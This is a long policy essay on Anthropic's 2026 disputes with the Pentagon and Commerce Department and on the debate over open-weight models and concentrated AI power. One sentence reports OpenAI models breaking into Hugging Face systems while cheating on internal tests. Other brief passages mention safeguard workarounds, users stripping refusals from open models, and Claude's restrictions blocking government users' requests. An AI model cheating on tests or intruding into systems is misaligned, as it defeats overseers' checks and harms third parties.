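Anthropic's main product is Claude, a general-purpose AI model that US intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides whom to kill.

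In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for AI. An official may lawfully read one person's public posts, for example, but AI could read everyone's and keep a file on each person. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

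Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

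Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified military systems, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

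Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have done Anthropic little harm, since the whole $200 million agreement was worth about 0.02 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors was a much bigger threat. Suppose a manufacturer sells the Pentagon $50 million of parts a year and spends $200,000 on Claude to run its accounts. Even if it preferred Claude to every alternative, it would drop Claude to avoid risking the $50 million. A government that buys from thousands of companies can use this threat to cut a supplier off from customers who have nothing to do with the military.

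Hegseth's formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower than his post. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on everything else. O'Brien and Toropin report, however, that Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look for other suppliers.

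### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it, or otherwise subvert it | These things, or "manipulate" a product |
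| Which court decided | A federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed the following week, according to AP. In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Lin found that once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or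 see what users ask it.

The government then argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's own conduct made this hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

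Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, but an official who really feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to have tried to force it to keep supplying the army.

The D.C. Circuit majority answered the point about deployed copies by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic's training shapes how each of them behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this influence counted as manipulation under the 2018 law, whatever Anthropic's motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the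 majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, which Lin had described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

The two courts disagree less about Claude than their rulings suggest. Much like Airbnb with its downloaded Chinese models, the Pentagon had a safe copy but depended on the supplier for the next version. That is a good reason to look for a second supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the first as a danger, since the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. Unpredictability isn't specific to Anthropic's models either. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk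 Label*, but the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors' models.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, so the government won largely because Congress had written the 2018 law more broadly.

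The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, and Henderson thought the word should cover only deliberate subversion of that kind, not restrictions that a company openly states in its contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier similarly criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

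Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill, then before Congress, that would forbid the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

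Courts have checked this power only partly and slowly. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It could keep operating while it waited for a ruling, but a start-up might not survive that long.

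### The June export controls

Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of users because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. It later publicly released Fable 5, which was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. A company can block users in other countries, but it can't easily tell which of its users in the United States are foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available.

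The order gave no details of the security concern. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could draw similar abilities from other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It argued that nobody could release a frontier model if regulators applied this standard to the whole industry.

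In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised, as it restored access, to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to make sure the models did not conflict with government priorities. Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of safeguard failures. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

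Anthropic therefore agreed to something close to the pre-release testing that supporters of licensing had proposed in 2023. But no statute specified what the tests should measure, how long they could take or how a company could appeal. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, having lost its best product in June because of a letter sent on a Friday evening. The bill that it circulated in October, which would have required officials to persuade a court before blocking a release, therefore looks less like an attempt at regulatory capture.

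It is unclear whether the government meant to punish Anthropic. Dean Ball, who worked briefly for the Trump administration on AI policy, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme hawkishness, but called it "cartoonish" either way. He noted that the administration also wanted to export advanced chips to China. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the choice of target is suspicious. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic itself had publicly said that Mythos was dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had given the government its legal argument by using that danger as branding.

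The June export order is in some ways better evidence for the libertarian camp than the designation. The designation left Anthropic free to sell to anyone outside military work, while the export order took a product away from what the company said were hundreds of millions of people. No court reviewed the order. Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by negotiating with the officials who had imposed them, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown was a concern for its plan to sell shares to the public.

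### A prediction that came true in an unexpected way

The libertarian camp correctly predicted that officials would try to control an AI developer and would cite national security, but it was wrong about how they would do it. It had concentrated on stopping new licensing laws, but the government used purchasing and export powers it already had. Defeating every AI bill in Congress and the states would not have prevented either action.

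The libertarian open-source camp had also expected the state to protect a few large firms from start-ups, but here the state acted against one of the largest. OpenAI gained a contract, but the government did not protect it from competition. The agreement on testing comes closer to the cartel that Andreessen warned about in 2023, since four large companies would help write a standard that smaller developers might later have to meet. So far the agreement covers how to judge and respond to safeguard failures, not who may build a model.

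People who had long warned about state power disagreed over the designation. Neil Chilson, a Republican who was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said it looked like "massive overreach" that would hurt the AI industry and the military. The Cato Institute joined a brief for Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free-speech group. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) filed another, and Ball signed a third with the Foundation for American Innovation. These people and groups objected to this use of state power even though many of them otherwise agreed with the government and many distrusted Anthropic.

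Some of the camp's investors and founders were less troubled. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military. Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by June, had called Anthropic "woke" and accused it of regulatory capture.

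A libertarian could defend the Pentagon on principle, because a buyer may refuse a seller's terms and the government was a buyer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on for essential missions.

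That would justify ending the contract, and hardly anyone disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another. It would not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop private companies from buying Claude for their own purposes, or the threat to force Anthropic to supply it. A libertarian who believes in freedom of contract should find both alarming.

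Other explanations fit the camp's silence or approval better. In 2023 Andreessen had named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI, and anyone who ranks that first may accept a good deal of state power to win. Some probably also felt that Anthropic deserved what it got because it had asked for regulation. There were financial interests too. Anduril sells to the Pentagon, and Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in defence companies and in OpenAI, which took over Anthropic's work.

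Andreessen did not explicitly endorse the designation, so his remark is weak evidence of what he thought of it. But anyone whose main concern is concentrated power should object when officials try to destroy a company for refusing a contract term, whichever company it is. Chilson and Cato did object. Among those who didn't, opposition to state control seems to have depended on who ran the state and which company it targeted.

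### Andreessen's accusation and Wiblin's reply

Andreessen complained that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. One of the people he meant was Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and has called for government oversight of frontier AI for years. Wiblin (2026) replied that Andreessen was reducing a complicated question to how much control the government should have. People who want oversight also care what officials do with it and on what terms. Someone may support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, and still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to open them.

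Wiblin adds that people can believe in a process, dislike a particular result, and weigh the two against each other without being hypocrites. For example, a person who thinks cities should decide what gets built may still oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing.

This answers Andreessen's accusation as he made it. A law that requires safety tests before release doesn't commit its supporters to letting the Pentagon use every product for surveillance. But Wiblin's fire chief example suggests a better argument that Andreessen could have made. The chief can extort money only because the law lets him close streets. People who create a power rarely choose who will use it later, and a licensing agency set up under one president would have passed to the next. In both the designation and the June order, officials made broad use of powers that Congress had granted for other reasons. Supporters of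 regulation should therefore want narrow definitions, published reasons and quick appeals, as well as good officials.

Wiblin also disagreed with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that if advances in AI are comparable to nuclear weapons, as Amodei has said, no government will tolerate a private company that could rival its army, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin objected that predicting what powerful people will do does not make their actions acceptable. He also doubted that this fear explained the Pentagon's behaviour, because a government worried about private armies of AI would have made rules for the whole industry and tried to stop foreign spies from stealing models, but this one punished one company and signed a contract with its rival.

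Later events have partly supported both Wiblin and Thompson. In his reply, recorded on 25 March, Wiblin thought Anthropic would probably win an injunction, and Lin granted one the next day. But the government's actions in June were closer to what Thompson expected, because officials treated a commercial product as a security threat and Anthropic accepted closer supervision to get it back.

### Who should set limits on military AI

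Luckey pointed out that even a contract term everyone would support, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes the term gets a say in those decisions, and voters cannot remove the chief executive of a software company as they can a president. Hegseth made the same complaint more crudely when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Luckey's argument deserves a separate answer because it does not depend on disliking Anthropic.

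Some of the evidence supports this worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander who needs a company's permission during an attack shares control with that company. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

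Other evidence supports the opposite view. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. He described the two limits as covering broad areas of use, not decisions about particular operations. The limits existed only on paper, because Anthropic could neither see what the military did with Claude nor stop it. The telephone call was for exceptions. A ban with no exceptions would have given the company no role in operations at all, though the Pentagon would have liked it even less.

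Wiblin concedes that a government may reasonably prefer suppliers who attach no conditions, and may drop one that does. But he thinks Luckey confuses democracy with obedience to whoever is in office. Democracies let people refuse work they think is wrong, whereas the state in China or North Korea can require it. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies that restrict military use as to say the military should decide for itself. He argues that a sensible defence secretary might even welcome such limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

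The comparison with OpenAI weakens the Pentagon's case further. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later amended its agreement. Sam Altman admitted the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Wiblin, by late March the Pentagon had accepted termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable when Anthropic asked for them.

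Both sides argued mainly about whether executives or the Pentagon should set the limits. Congress has a better claim than either, because legislators are elected and must debate in public, and a statute would bind every supplier and every future secretary. The Pentagon could say that "all lawful uses" already leaves the matter to Congress. That would be a good answer if the law adequately covered AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic denied that it does. A contract term is a poor substitute for a law because the Pentagon can get around it by changing suppliers, as it did within hours.

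### Coercion or a quarrel between partners

The AI-ethics camp's allies in labour and civil liberties sided with Anthropic in court. The American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO union, joined a brief with socially minded investors and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed another. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse does not list the AI Now Institute, DAIR or the Open Markets Institute among the outside parties in the D.C. Circuit case. Gary Marcus, who shares some of the camp's complaints about the industry but isn't really a member, criticised the June order. He thought it would drive Chinese-born researchers home and make investors wonder whether American AI companies were safe investments.

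These groups treated the designation as state coercion. The camp's own theory suggests another reading, that the government and Anthropic were partners disagreeing over terms. AI Now's 2025 report had described AI companies moving steadily closer to the military, and Anthropic fits that description. It sought the clearance and the contract, and it allowed offensive cyber operations. Its limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so for a foreigner under surveillance with Claude's help, there would have been little difference between the two sides. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

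The partnership also survived. While Lin was considering the case, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. After June it promised even closer cooperation. The dispute did not reduce Anthropic's appeal to customers either. In the first week of March more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, and in May investors valued the company at nearly a trillion dollars. A commenter on Wiblin's reply worried that people were becoming uncritical supporters of Anthropic just because it had stood up to an obviously bad actor.

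Both readings are partly right. The government and Anthropic wanted to work together and agreed on most of what Claude could do for the military, so it was a quarrel between partners. It became coercion when the government threatened to cut Anthropic off from private customers and to prosecute it, which a business partner usually cannot do.

This is hard to explain with a theory in which companies use the state. Anthropic was rich, technically ahead and well connected, and officials still took its best product off the market in an evening. The camp also can't easily say that the rest of the industry was using the government against a competitor. OpenAI profited from the designation, but Wiblin counts it and Microsoft among those who supported Anthropic's challenge. TechNet and three other trade associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If large technology companies had controlled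 the government's policy, the government would have dropped the designation.

The AI-ethics camp can still point out that other companies did what the government wanted, so Anthropic's resistance did little to hinder the Pentagon. It can add that most people had no say at any stage. Neither the Americans whom the Pentagon might watch nor Anthropic's foreign employees took part in the negotiations, and the models returned when executives and officials had reached an understanding. That part of the theory still holds, although it describes power that companies and the state share, and in 2026 the state was the stronger partner.

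For libertarians, the case weakens the assumption that a private company is a reliable check on the state. Anthropic held out over the contract in February, although Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from every federal agency and from the Pentagon's partners. In June, with its two newest models offline and a share sale ahead, it compromised. Its customers could not protect themselves, because they used Fable on computers that Anthropic controlled. Neither the company nor the Commerce Department could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. The camps' next dispute was over models with open weights, which people can download.

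## The 2026 open-weights letter and its critics

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up whose work underlies Cursor's Composer 2, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump administration officials again discussed how to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios's reporting, lists the options as limits on purchases, cybersecurity warnings and pressure from regulators. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to use their technology. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration was also considering a ban, partly to prevent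 a crippling cyberattack.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). According to Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the signatories appealed to American competitiveness and did not name China or Moonshot.

### The letter's argument about power

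The signatories argue that competition from open models keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They say open models let customers control their own data, adapt a model to their work and avoid lock-in to one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose systems can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

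If 1,000 hospitals use one company's closed model, and it breaks down on 1 percent of days, all 1,000 lose it together on three or four days a year. If each hospital instead runs its own copy of an equally unreliable open model, about ten hospitals are without it on an average day. The total downtime is the same, but a failure at the provider, or a government order to it, can no longer cut off every hospital at once. Anthropic's customers had seen this risk in June, when the company switched off two models for everyone.

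If the model contains a hidden security weakness, all 1,000 hospitals running their own copies have it, and the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. The provider of a closed model could fix the problem for every customer at once. Open weights therefore protect customers from their provider, and from anyone who can give that provider orders, better than from defects in the model.

Recent evidence supported the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the letter's first 25 signatories, while trying to cheat on internal tests. But a criminal could direct an open model with the same abilities at any target, and no company could close that person's account.

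The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses first.

The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This helps newcomers catch up cheaply, so companies with the best models have reason to dislike it. The signatories want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying rather than sweeping limits on the technique. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called this position on distillation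 the only surprising part of the letter.

Andreessen Horowitz had spent three years warning about government, but the letter it signed warns about power held by "a few providers" and asks for public investment. The letter treats the state as a possible source of money and of bad restrictions, but not as the likely holder of concentrated power.

### Who signed, and why

The list grew to 77 organisations by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and to 235 by 2 August, by Willison's count. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, puts the total at more than 270 as of 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Of the six companies the Open Markets Institute names as the leading AI corporations, only Anthropic did not sign. Nor did AI Now, DAIR, Open Markets or any union.

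The signatories had different reasons to want open models:

| Signatory | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More organisations buy chips to run models | Little, since closed developers need chips too |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | More customers rent cloud computers | Sales of closed models, their own or those of companies they have invested in |
| OpenAI | Less risk that officials decide which models companies may offer | Customers who switch to cheaper models |
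| Replit and DoorDash | Lower costs and more control | Little |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Cheaper models for its start-ups | Some of the value of its stake in OpenAI |
| Palantir | Models it can run for government clients without an AI supplier's supervision | Little |
| Hugging Face and Mozilla | A larger community of open developers | Support for fuller openness, if people settle for weights alone |

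Forlini thinks some of the signatories' concern is probably genuine but that all have a business interest in preventing a ban. Nvidia may come to depend on users of open models as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, told her that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had reason to fear further intervention.

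The AI-ethics camp can fairly ask how much open weights could disperse power if the companies it considers too powerful endorse them. The letter commits nobody to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both businesses still depend on closed models.

Libertarians can reply that a remedy may work even if a powerful company profits from it. IBM backed Linux for its own reasons, and Linux still weakened Microsoft. What a company gains from open weights also depends on what it sells. Nvidia's enthusiasm is good evidence that open weights do not threaten its power over chips, but much weaker evidence about whether they threaten companies that depend on selling closed models. OpenAI and Google signed late, after people had noticed their absence, so they may have been protecting their reputations.

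Palantir's signature raises a different problem for both camps, because running its own model frees an immigration agency from its supplier just as it frees a hospital. Anthropic had tried to limit by contract what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the Pentagon had to negotiate because it wanted future versions. The developer of an open model can write similar limits into a licence but cannot see whether anyone obeys them. Open weights can therefore move power from AI companies to the institutions that use AI on people.

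### Anthropic's answer

In a response Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition without addressing his main fears, because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

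Amodei is most afraid that an authoritarian government, probably China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This would be power concentration in the strict sense, with a foreign state holding the power. Open weights have little effect on this risk, since China could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack. Open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

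He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would eventually have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to some cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

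Amodei accepts the letter's points about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. But he doubts that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is an engineered virus, because a defence could take years. This is also the hard case for Howard's 2023 argument that defenders outnumber attackers. Amodei wants to settle the question with tests.

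Those tests might apply the same rules to open and closed models but affect them differently. Suppose two companies train identical models that could help someone make a pathogen. One sells access, blocks dangerous requests and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. The other trains its model to refuse, then publishes the weights, and users remove the refusals. A tester who asks what a determined criminal could do would pass the closed model and fail the open one. That could be the right decision if the model were that dangerous, but it would leave the most powerful models with the companies that keep theirs closed. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and says nobody should assume the result in advance.

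Critics also suspected a commercial motive. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) adds in its full headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". That is unfair to Anthropic's support for testing, which would also bind the company. It is fairer about chips and distillation, because limits on either would slow the Chinese developers who undercut Anthropic's prices. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, without waiting for a law, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, an ability that had helped people extract Claude's reasoning.

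Amodei's plan depends on American officials to control the supply of chips, and it would keep a handful of American companies in the lead. Someone in Brazil or India might prefer that to a Chinese lead but would have no more say over it than over a Chinese one.

### The call to pace the frontier

The day after Amodei's response, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. People signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

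The signatories fear that AI will soon automate much of AI research, so that each model helps build a stronger one faster than anybody can test it. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. They therefore asked Washington to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

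State legislators soon went further. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state frontier AI laws urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The employees' statement puts loss of control first, but it also matters to people who worry most about concentrated power, because somebody would have to set the pace of AI development. Andreessen would see an agreement among the largest developers about how fast to improve their products as a cartel, and competition authorities would normally be suspicious of it too. A public body could set the pace instead, but it would have the control over who can enter the market that libertarians feared in 2023.

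### Scott's critique of both letters

The fullest left-wing criticism covers both documents. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an article for the left-wing news site Truthout, argues that they would fit together into a two-tier system. Downloadable models would spread through offices, schools and public agencies, while a few companies kept the most powerful systems, the data centres and much of the influence over the rules. (The writer, Tim Scott, is not the Republican senator.)

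Scott does not think this requires a secret agreement. Both groups assume that AI development will continue, that private companies will own the results, and that public institutions will pay for and adopt them. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, while some of their employees signed the other letter. One company can gain from both by selling computers to people who run open models and keeping its best model to itself.

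Scott's argument about ownership follows Widder and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that open models still depend on other companies' compute. He adds that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the markets for AI chips and cloud services, all signed the letter. These companies are asking for openness in models, a different layer from the concentrated ones they own. Scott accepts that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some real independence, but thinks people who download a model still get no say over data centres, working conditions or how institutions use it.

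Scott concedes that many employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may be sincere, and that coordinated restraint may be necessary. He asks who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger that decision, and how anyone would stop the largest laboratories from shaping the rules. He warns that expensive testing and reporting requirements could exclude universities and small developers while large companies absorb the cost. Andreessen could have written that warning, but he wants the government to leave the market alone, while Scott wants the public to have more power over it.

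The same article finds that both letters leave out workers. Open models hide the work of the people who labelled their data, and a safety programme would need more of these workers to test models and read disturbing material. Neither letter mentions pay standards, collective bargaining or protection from workplace surveillance. The omission proves little about the employees' statement, which makes one narrow request, but it is a more serious gap in the open-weights letter, whose signatories promise shared prosperity and ask for public money. A government that pays for datasets and testing tools could insist on decent conditions for the people who make them.

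Scott also considers release dangerous. Like Amodei, he warns that nobody can recall a published model, and he adds that people can hide harmful behaviour in their copies and pass them on. He lists fraud, cyberattacks, non-consensual sexual imagery and help with weapons as possible results, and expects developers, vendors and institutions to blame one another afterwards.

Scott goes further here than Widder and colleagues, who mainly argued that openness does too little to disperse power. If release is also dangerous and irreversible, the AI-ethics camp has a reason to restrict some open models even where they would weaken a large company. But Scott also complains that closed providers can monitor users, raise prices and withdraw access, and a company needs some of the same control to repair or recall a dangerous model. To prevent both problems, someone other than the company would need the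 power to recall models, and a public agency with that power would need close supervision.

The wider camp has not settled the question. A 2024 chapter hosted by the AI Now Institute says that openness can be a "cornerstone" of efforts to reverse corporate consolidation, though not a panacea. Mozilla, which had worked with Open Markets on monopoly, signed the letter that Scott criticises. The disagreement is mild over small models with no dangerous abilities, which even Amodei welcomes. It is harder to resolve when a capable model could free thousands of businesses from a dominant supplier but also help a few people carry out an attack.

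### A commons, better defences and local independence

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, expects a handful of private laboratories to hold the power, mainly by deciding who can do advanced research and what they can study. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make it.

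He wants openness, within limits. He proposes a research commons, a large shared institution where scientists from universities and companies could use state-of-the-art models and enough compute to work near the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. His model is the internet, which became an open network because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed parts that anyone could build on.

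Money is the main difficulty. Konwinski writes that a new frontier model can cost billions of dollars to train. A commons with $1 billion a year could afford a $3 billion model every three years if it spent money on nothing else. He accepts that it could not match the laboratories' budgets and hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to better methods. Even if it never built the most advanced model, it could train experts who do not work for the companies and let them check the companies' safety claims. Libertarians would worry about the government funding, and Scott would point out that the private laboratories would keep everything they own.

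In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez also reject the choice between leaving power to a few laboratories and letting dangerous open models spread without oversight.

Vitalik Buterin proposes a different way to avoid that choice, which he calls d/acc, usually short for defensive or decentralised accelerationism. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that are more useful for defence than for attack, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of disease. If defences are strong and widely available, governments have less reason to confine AI to a trusted few.

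EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (1 December 2026) reports Buterin's objections to what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories build a lead over less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt. Buterin expects the winners to hold the power, however good their intentions. He also expects the laboratories to distrust one another along the way, since each can think of itself as the safe one.

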